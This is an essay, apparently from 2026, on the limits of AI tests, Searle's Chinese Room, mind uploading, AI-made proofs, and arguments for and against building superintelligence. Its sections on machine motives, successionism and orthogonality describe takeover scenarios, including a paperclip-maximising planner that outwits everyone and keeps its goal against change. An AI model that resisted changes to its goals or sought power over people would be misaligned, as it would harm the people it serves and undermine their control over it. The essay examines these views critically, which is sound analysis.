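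Chollet's own test has held up less well than his definition of intelligence. He designed the ARC puzzles to be easy for people and to defeat memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the best entry in the 2025 competition for the second version scored 24%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, which is interactive, so nobody can now say that puzzles of this kind are beyond machines. MindStudio, a software company, points out that this run used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and that the team behind the test does not regard such a score as proof of general intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency, which accuracy alone does not measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than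 a thousand.

Models still get some easy questions wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, they averaged 86%. Most of the errors were in visual perception. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect even very capable systems to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures alone do not show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of test does not show that a system has general intelligence.

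The drop to 86% may also be less dramatic than it looks. If a system is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. But reliability matters a lot in long projects. If a research project takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the same system will succeed only about 22% of the time. Agents can do much better if they notice and correct their own mistakes, so their progress at AI research may depend as much on this ability as on how well they do at their best.

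## Whether solving problems amounts to understanding

Every test described so far measures what machines do. The American philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass all of them and still understand nothing. He was willing to grant every ability that futurists predict for machines, so better scores would not refute his argument. His objection matters only for questions that depend on whether a machine understands, such as whether it could have motives of its own or whether a person could live on as software.

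### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, the Yale researcher Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about short stories, using "scripts" of background information. Some AI researchers said that these programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the computer's job himself:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. To him it is all squiggles.
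2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch purely by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to pass back in response.
4. Unknown to him, the first batch is a script, the second is a story, and the third is a set of questions about it. The symbols he passes back are the answers, and the rules are so good that a native speaker could have written them.
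5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing that he hasn't done, so the program can't make the computer understand Chinese either.

Searle concluded that a program works only on the form of symbols, and that form alone never supplies meaning. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as one, but he held that a thinking machine would need the brain's causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain physically produces a mind. Such a machine might be made of different materials, as an artificial heart is. But he argued that simulating a brain would not be enough, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza.

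The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a memorised program might produce an understanding that the man has no access to. In a thought experiment by David Cole, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, each of Cole's neurons is conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, they would wrongly doubt that together they produced a man who understands only English.

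The story also makes the work in the room look far smaller than it would be. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) does roughly 200 billion calculations for each word or part of a word it produces. A man doing one calculation per second would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. People's intuitions about a man with a rule book are probably a poor guide to a process of that size. Searle therefore hasn't proved that a program can't understand, and the systems reply doesn't settle the question either.

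### Dreyfus, Bishop and Smith

Hubert Dreyfus, a colleague of Searle's at Berkeley, had been criticising AI since 1965. He argued that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture important features of human mental life, such as intuition and the unspoken background that people rely on to make sense of a situation. He also accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. They assumed that an early success was the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence, when the path might end much sooner. J. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, illustrates the fallacy in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* with a monkey that gets slightly nearer to the moon by climbing a tree but will never reach it that way.

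This is a good warning against extrapolating, but it can't show that an approach will fail. We know that trees are no use for reaching the moon because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Dreyfus's more specific objection was to rules that programmers write down, whereas today's language models learn from examples. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that doesn't follow symbolic rules. If it is, engineers could perhaps build such a machine too.

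Bishop has three arguments that computation alone can't yield a mind, including the Chinese Room and a *reductio ad absurdum* he calls "Dancing with Pixies". For the *reductio*, suppose a robot feels something because its computer runs a certain program. During any one run, the computer goes through a fixed series of states. A cup of tea also goes through a series of physical states, and somebody could pair these one by one with the computer's. Under that pairing, the tea has carried out the same computation, so it should have the same feelings. The same would be true of a chair or a rock, so the world would be full of tiny minds. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that running a program can't produce feelings.

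The usual reply is that a computer running a program would also have responded correctly to different inputs, whereas the tea would not. But Bishop compares only a single run with a fixed input, so the robot's other possible responses never occur. His critics therefore have to explain how those responses could affect what the robot feels. They may be able to, since it seems reasonable that whether something computes depends partly on what it would do with other inputs.

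Bishop takes his remaining argument from the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, while a machine bound by the system cannot, so mathematical insight must be more than computation. But the mathematician knows the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent. A machine can also prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true. And if the system were complicated enough to describe everything a mathematician can work out, nobody could simply see that it was consistent.

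Bishop infers from these arguments that there is a "humanity gap", meaning that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone, so the singularity will never come. Only Penrose's argument could support this, because the other two are about feeling and understanding, which a machine might lack without performing any worse. Chess is a discouraging precedent for his claim, because a strong player working with a program used to play better than the program alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

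The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is calculation with representations, such as the pixels of a medical scan. Judgement is careful thought by someone who is committed to the world those representations describe and takes responsibility for getting it right. If a program reports that a scan is clear but the patient is obviously ill, a doctor will distrust the scan, because she cares about the patient and treats the image only as evidence. Smith thought that AI systems reckon extremely well but do not judge, because nothing matters to them and they don't grasp the difference between their data and the world. He did not rule out that a machine could someday judge.

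Smith's distinction is easier to test than Searle's. If judgement affects results, machines without it will make mistakes that people would not, and they won't outperform people at everything until they have judgement or something that does the same job. Otherwise, machines can surpass people without it.

### Kurzweil's hope of living on as software

Searle applied his Chinese room argument to Kurzweil's claims in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil had suggested that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did more thinking than Kasparov. Searle replied with a chess version of the room, in which a man who has never heard of chess wins by looking up meaningless symbols in a book and passing others back. He thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers. Deep Blue examined 200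 million positions per second and scored each final position, but in his view it did not know that its symbols stood for chess pieces, or for anything else.

Searle's argument does not undermine Kurzweil's forecasts of what machines will do, since Deep Blue won at chess whether or not it understood the game. But it does threaten his hopes for people, whom he expects to scan their brains and run the result on better hardware, so that "we will be software, not hardware". If Searle is right, the result would be a simulation of a mind, and nobody would be conscious to enjoy the longer life. Its behaviour could not reassure anyone, because a programmer can already make a computer print "I am conscious".

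Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that uploads could be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a brain one neuron at a time with chips that send the same signals, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, the person would at some point have lost most of their experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

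This is a decent argument, but Searle has a reply. He had no objection to an artificial brain that duplicated the causal powers of a real one. But a chip might send the right signals without duplicating those powers, just as a loudspeaker can reproduce a singer's voice without a throat. The person would then lose consciousness and no outside observer could tell, odd as that seems. No instrument detects consciousness, so Chalmers has made survival plausible but has not established it.

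Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, and it seems natural to think the biological one is Dave and the digital one is a copy. It is unclear why destroying the original brain would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking a person could survive in this way, but says he would hesitate to try it.

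If Searle's argument is sound, people cannot survive by becoming software, but machines could still outperform them.

### Machines without motives

In 2014 Searle used the same argument against Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had warned that a superintelligent machine might destroy humanity in pursuit of some goal. Searle answered that such a machine would have no goals of its own. He argued that fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if the malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. He could easily imagine a person programming robots to kill, but he thought it unrealistic to imagine computers setting out to kill on their own, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

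Bostrom was worried about machines that are very good at planning and pursue something other than what people want. Such machines need not be malicious or conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) notes that he had called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning conscious experiences. Software can already do great damage without any motive. In 2012, faulty trading algorithms at Knight Capital lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes.

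In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts Searle's view of consciousness for the sake of argument and shows that it makes no difference to what a machine does. Häggström uses "z-desire" (*z* for zombie) for whatever a machine has in place of a desire. A chess program that adjusts itself by playing copies of itself may come to favour putting both rooks on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. Searle would say that the program has only a z-desire to put them there, but the rooks still end up on the c-file. A z-desire to get rid of humanity would likewise be as effective as a real desire.

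Häggström also notes that Searle badly damaged his own case by conceding that a computer program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some people plan and carry out murders, so a machine that duplicated their behaviour would too, whether or not it had any inner life.

Bishop agrees with Searle that a robot without understanding can't form its own goals and would try to subjugate people only if engineers programmed it to. Yet he regards autonomous machines as a serious danger because they understand so little. In one of his examples, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology book cost $23,698,655.93, a price nobody had wanted or programmed. He fears that autonomous weapons on a tense border could escalate in the same way.

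An intelligence explosion doesn't require consciousness either, because a machine only has to produce designs for better machines. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, since systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. In a later reply to his critics, he adds that the argument would still work if intelligence meant understanding, because systems that understood more could build others that understood more still. Searle could reject this second version because he denies that programs understand anything, but that objection doesn't apply to the behavioural version.

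### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Mathematics makes this question hard because solving its great problems had always seemed to require understanding. Klainerman recounts that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it. On October 6 the company released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

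*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appeared three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-produced solutions will disrupt this process, and that young mathematicians will no longer develop their abilities by working on problems.

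The medallists are worried about what people will lose, and they say almost nothing about what machines lack, which was Searle's concern. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, likewise says the primary goal of mathematics is to expand *human* understanding. A machine can't understand things for people any more than it can exercise for them, so even a machine with a perfect mind could not reach this goal without them.

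Whether a machine understands mathematics does not determine whether people will lose their own understanding of it. A machine could understand mathematics as deeply as anyone ever has, but publish proofs so long and so numerous that nobody could absorb them. Everything the medallists fear could then happen. Another machine might understand nothing, as Searle would insist, yet write proofs so clear that every student learned from them and mathematicians gained understanding.

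Klainerman makes both kinds of claim, about what machines lack and what he fears people will lose. He doubts that machines can come up with new theories, partly because they learn from finished texts, which leave out most of the thinking that led to the ideas. He also worries about doctoral students, because they usually start by extending other people's work, and AI can now do much of that for them.

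Klainerman illustrates the difference between a proof and an explanation with two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory changed algebra. But Abel understood mathematics well, so a proof that doesn't explain its result is poor evidence that whoever found it lacked understanding. Klainerman's own work on the stability of black holes runs to well over two thousand pages, and he would very much like a shorter, more conceptual proof.

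The same caution applies to the Navier–Stokes result. Klainerman says it teaches little about real fluids, because its solutions are highly unphysical. He would once have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to construct such a solution by hand. But his criticism applies mostly to the problem, since a person who found the same solution would have taught us no more about fluids.

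A better test of what machines lack would be whether they come up with concepts that mathematicians adopt and build on. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman thinks this prediction is irresponsible. If Tsimerman is right, machines will have understanding in the sense that matters to mathematicians, although Searle would still deny that they understand in his sense. People could then lose more than they do now, because machines would also be doing the conceptual work that Klainerman expects people to keep doing.

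Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. For example, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any individual to absorb fully. He says a "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what AI produces, as such groups have done with human work. That could well succeed, but the interpreters would need the kind of training that mathematicians have so far gained largely by solving problems themselves.

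## Whether surpassing human intelligence is worth aiming for

A machine could surpass people at every task, with or without understanding anything, and it would still be an open question whether anyone should build it. People who think someone should have four main arguments:

1. The argument from abundance: science and technology do most to improve people's lives, and superintelligent machines would speed them up enormously.
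2. The argument from enhancement: by merging with intelligent machines, people could overcome disease, ageing and the limits of their own brains.
3. The argument from greater minds: more intelligent minds are valuable in themselves, so a world that contains them is better, even if they replace us.
4. The argument from pre-emption: someone will build superintelligence anyway, so careful people should do it before careless or malicious ones can.

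Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest. The arguments from abundance and enhancement are based on benefits to people, whereas the argument from greater minds could succeed even if every human ended up worse off. The argument from pre-emption could persuade someone who wishes that superintelligence were impossible.

### Cures and abundance

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman argues that ideas and the ability to act on them have long been the main limits on human progress. He expects cheap intelligence and energy to remove both limits in the 2030s, so that with "good governance" people could in theory have anything else. Kurzweil puts more weight on longer lives. He expects that by about the early 2030s, medicine will add at least a year to the life expectancy of health-conscious people for every year that passes.

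More intelligence would quite plausibly speed up science. But the argument also requires that the benefits reach people and that there is no safer way to get them. Altman's proviso about governance matters because of the first requirement.

Many of the promised benefits may not require machines that exceed people at everything. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and biologists use its predictions for more than 200 million proteins to study diseases and look for drugs. It can't write an email or take over a laboratory. More general systems are also useful well below superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI is already speeding up discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. They also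 call building smarter AI imperative, but their examples show that AI can do these things without being smarter than people in every way.

Microsoft says it wants something in between. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its superintelligence team, promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people. He has said this would tend towards systems for particular fields, such as medicine, rather than one unlimited, autonomous machine.

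Supporters of general superintelligence can reply that curing ageing, unlike predicting a protein's shape, requires somebody to choose which hypotheses to test, combine findings from many fields and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. A machine that did all this better than any team of scientists would probably be good at much else, so there may be no narrow tool for the hardest problems. But people could do this work with the help of narrow tools and general assistants. The cure would then probably arrive later rather than never, so the argument from abundance is mostly about how soon the benefits come.

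How soon superintelligence arrives matters a great deal to people who are dying. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Suppose you have 40 years left to live, would have 400 if superintelligence went well, and care only about your life expectancy. You would then accept up to a 90% chance that it kills everyone, because a 10% chance of 400 years gives the same life expectancy as a guaranteed 40.

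This figure is so high because the only alternative considered is never building superintelligence. Waiting is a much better alternative. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7% of the people now alive would lose their chance of a much longer life during a ten-year delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, such a delay is better for the average person as long as it lowers the risk below about 14%. Old people have more reason to hurry than young people do. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, and counting them would favour caution much more strongly, because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever existing.

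More capable technology can also do more harm. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this case in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000). A 1998 conversation with Kurzweil and Searle had alarmed him because Kurzweil expected intelligent robots so soon. Joy thought that small groups, or even individuals, would be able to misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities. He also warned that what they made might copy itself. If he is right, attackers will have abundant intelligence too. Defenders will also have more of it, so this objection isn't decisive, but they may have to stop every attack of this kind.

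### Merging with machines

Kurzweil responds to the fear that machines will leave people behind by arguing that people will become the machines. He expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and he expects the artificial part of each mind to keep improving until it does almost all the thinking. Altman also writes that "the merge happens slowly".

Merging can be good for the people who do it only if they survive the process. The political scientist Charles Rubin doubts that they would. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, he argues that a person's robotic continuation would think far faster, never have to forget anything and perceive the world through different senses. The closest comparison he finds is between adults and the babies they once were, whom they know about only from what others tell them.

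But this comparison partly supports Kurzweil's view, because nobody thinks growing up is a way of dying. People might accept even a very large change if it happened gradually and they welcomed each step.

Even if the person survives the merger, the artificial part of the mind may not share that person's goals. If that part does 999 of every 1,000 calculations, its goals will largely determine what the merged being does, so Kurzweil still has to solve the problem of giving machines good goals.

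### The value of limits

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) dated May 15, Pope Leo XIV (2026) objects to the wish itself to escape human limits. In its third chapter he criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, which in its more radical forms looks forward to a new evolutionary stage in which humanity surpasses itself. He opposes an outlook that "devalues human limits" and promises salvation by purely technical means, but he does not oppose technology as such, and he welcomes progress that relieves suffering. He concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed".

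Some of his premises are theological: he holds that God created human beings, and that people become able to recognise God when they accept that they are finite. He also holds that people can truly become "more than human" through God's grace, which, as he quotes Thomas Aquinas, "surpasses every capability of created nature". If this is true, transhumanists are looking for transcendence in the wrong place. But someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept it. Nor would it show by itself that enhancement is wrong, since grace could presumably reach a person who had an artificial hip or was 300 years old.

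Leo XIV has other premises that don't require religious belief. One is that treating human beings as something to be perfected makes it easier to regard some lives as less worthy, and to ask the most vulnerable to make "necessary sacrifices" for the species. The history of eugenics supports this. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled, in the name of improving the population. Transhumanists reply that those programmes were coercive, whereas they want people to choose for themselves. That difference matters, but people can have much less freedom to refuse enhancement once employers expect it of everyone.

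He also makes arguments that an atheist could accept. He says that compassion, generosity and wisdom often grow out of weakness and loss, and that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, because people who love can always be hurt. He warns that when people make intelligence the measure of everything, it crowds out affection, commitment and relationships.

Transhumanists reply that the value lies in how people respond to limits such as disease, not in the limits themselves. A fire can bring out a firefighter's courage, but nobody would start one for that reason. Likewise, a child's leukaemia may bring out great love in her parents, but they would still desperately want her cured.

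In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to test such intuitions, which they called the reversal test. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some human quality should also consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think neither change would be good, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. For example, few people who defend the value of a limited lifespan think life would be richer if everyone died at 40. They may have an explanation, such as that our institutions and expectations suit lives of the present length, but they can't just assume that the present length is best.

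This reply works well for particular limits but much less well for all of them together. Some goods depend on vulnerability, since nobody can care for a being that needs nothing or forgive one that never does wrong. Ending leukaemia would leave plenty of need in the world, but ending every weakness would not. Since Leo XIV accepts cures and objects to "a presumed transcendence of all limits", he and a moderate transhumanist disagree less than their language suggests. They still disagree about how far to go, especially on ageing, which is both a cause of disease and one of the limits he thinks people mature through.

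### Successors

Some people welcome superintelligence even if humans do not share in it. Moravec thought people should give their "mind children" every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". This view is now called successionism. Its most eminent supporter is probably Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by trial and error.

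Sutton has a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or other body speaks for the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The argument concludes that power will pass to artificial minds, or perhaps to augmented humans. Its last premise, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is doubtful for individuals, since the cleverest people rarely rule their countries, but it is more plausible for gaps as large as the one between humans and other apes. Even if the argument is sound, it shows only what will happen, not whether it would be good. On that question, Sutton says people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers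 and be horrified.

But thinking of machines as our offspring does not make them like children in the ways that matter. Most parents are glad when their children surpass them, partly because they know roughly what kind of life the children will have, can see that it is good, and don't expect the children to take what they own and leave them to die.

Rubin argues that nobody can judge that a future of machine successors would be better than ours. Moravec and Kurzweil have to describe that future in terms that appeal to humans, but if the machines are as different from us as they predict, human ideas of a good life may not apply to them. Rubin compares us to the lemur-like ancestor of humans, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified by ours. His argument may count equally against calling the machine future worse, but anyone who proposes to give up something known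 to be valuable needs a reason to think the replacement is at least as good.

Moravec and his allies also appeal to evolution, which they say has always replaced lesser forms with greater ones. Rubin replies that evolution gives people no reason to help the machines, which should be able to win without help if they really are superior competitors.

The strongest version of the argument relies on the premise that some minds matter more than others, rather than on evolution. Most people think a human's death is worse than a mouse's, partly because humans have richer mental lives. By the same reasoning, a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's might matter far more than we do. Many people resist this by saying that all beings capable of reasoning and moral choice have equal worth, just as a physicist's life matters no more than a bus driver's. This view is respectable, but its defenders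 have to explain why there should be a threshold for equal worth and why humans are above it.

But even if greater minds matter more, it does not follow that they should replace us. They would have to be conscious, and if Searle is right about computers, a galaxy full of brilliant machines might contain no experience at all. Bostrom has called this possibility "a Disneyland without children", and nobody knows how to rule it out. If the machines are conscious and happy, people could create them without giving up their own existence, since there is plenty of room in the galaxy. Successionists therefore need to show why humans must disappear, not just why machines should exist.

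Some people call it "speciesist" to insist on human survival. Elon Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page called him a speciesist for this reason. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. A person who doesn't want herself or her children to be killed is asking only that human interests count for something. The charge is therefore mistaken unless she also denies that the machines' interests count.

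The word "superhuman" can make replacement sound more reasonable than it is. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that people who use the word reduce being human to performing tasks efficiently and lose sight of what people value about it. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

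Bengio could reply that the word "superhuman" is harmless in a warning. A chess program is superhuman at chess, and nobody concludes that it is more than a person. Machines could also be dangerous without having any empathy. Vallor agrees that powerful AI needs better governance, so her argument does little to weaken such warnings. But it is a good objection to successionism, which has to infer that machines are better beings from the claim that they perform better.

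### Whether greater intelligence brings better values

Successionists could fill this gap if more intelligent beings also had better values. The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake.

The usual argument is that goals and the ability to achieve them are different parts of a planner. Suppose a machine predicts the results of each possible action, scores them and takes the action with the highest score. If its designers want it to make paperclips, the score is the number of paperclips. They could improve its predictions until it outwitted everyone on Earth, without changing the scoring rule. It would eventually understand human morality, but that knowledge would affect its choices only where it helped produce paperclips. It would also have a reason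 to keep its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if the goal changed.

Kant would have disagreed, because he held that reason itself requires morality. Suppose an agent considers making a promise it intends to break. Its plan works only if people generally trust promises, but if everyone acted on the same principle, nobody would trust them. The agent therefore has to make an exception for itself that it can't rationally justify, so a fully rational agent would not make the promise. Chalmers points out that if greater intelligence makes agents more rational, and greater rationality makes them more moral, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion".

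The paperclip machine may have no reason to care that it is making an unjustified exception for itself. It can see that its principle would not work if everyone followed it, but not everyone does, and the false promise gets it more paperclips. A Kantian can say that such a machine is not really rational, only very good at finding means to an end. Even if that is true, the machine could still outwit everyone. To rule out this danger, a Kantian would have to show that nobody can build a very capable planner without making it rational in Kant's richer sense, which seems very hard.

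Moral insight might not save humanity either. A Kantian superintelligence would respect people as rational beings. But if the morally best world is the one with the most happiness, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with minds that are easier to make happy. That possibility raises the question of whether people who hope for a wise superintelligence would accept its judgment.

However, the orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, not that one is likely. Companies train models on human writing and then try to give them decent values, so the goals of a real system won't be a random draw from all possible goals. The thesis does imply that companies can't rely on intelligence alone to produce those values.

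### Building it before someone worse does

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite its dangers. The first was that it would lead to a much better world. The second was that stopping it would be difficult and risky, because the cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying. Many people in AI companies have reasoned that if superintelligence is coming anyway, it is better for people who worry about safety to build it.

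This argument is a reason to prefer one builder over another, not a reason to think superintelligence is good, and even that preference depends on how the race works. Suppose a careless company will build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a careful company could build it with a 5% risk. If the careful company can simply take the other's place, it should. But suppose it has only an even chance of winning, and competition makes both companies hurry, raising its own risk to 15% and the careless company's to 30%. The overall risk is then 22.5%, so the careful company has made things worse by joining. Any company can also make this argument, because any company can think of itself as the careful one.

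Joy proposed relinquishment instead, an agreement not to pursue certain dangerous technologies. His model was the renunciation of biological weapons, which the United States announced in 1969 and most countries later joined by treaty. Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground, where only irresponsible people would do it. His point about secrecy holds for genetics and nanotechnology, whose small laboratories are easy to hide. Training the largest AI models takes enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing power needed. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty on a large scale, so a promise without inspections would not be enough.

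If such an agreement held, the argument from pre-emption would lose its main premise, that someone will build superintelligence anyway. A company that accepts the argument only reluctantly should therefore be among the first to want an agreement. OpenAI's leaders held this position by late 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman called himself a natural accelerationist and said he had regretfully come to support a cap.

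### Calls for a limit

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement doesn't call for a ban on all AI. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring great improvements in health and prosperity, so the signatories think people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence.

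The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. People this different can't all have the same reasons for signing, and the demand avoids most of the disagreements about why superintelligence would be bad.

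In a poll of 2,000 US adults that the institute released at the same time, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Some of the 64% want proof of safety first and may be happy with the goal, so the poll shows strong opposition to the present way of pursuing superintelligence but does not show that most Americans reject the goal itself.

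Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30, 2026, is less strict. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their main reason is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

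This implies that the heads of OpenAI want people to remain in charge even of a machine with good values. Neither a successionist nor a Kantian who trusted a wiser mind could agree. OpenAI still wants machines that surpass people, but only by as much as people can control.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, despite real harm to its competitive position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit"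 on the same day. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Both companies have accepted some disadvantage, but so far each decides for itself when to stop.

A shared limit requires a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of writing. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ to the words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its loss is the average of −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely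 words. Lower is better, and perplexity has fallen steadily as models have improved. Unlike an exam score, it doesn't reach its best possible value as soon as models get good.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also objected to basing a limit on loss. He thinks that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that limiting it would push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

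The measure misses a lot because companies train models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can make them far more capable while hardly changing their loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. That gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would be a considerable slowdown, but it would not limit how far machines can surpass people.

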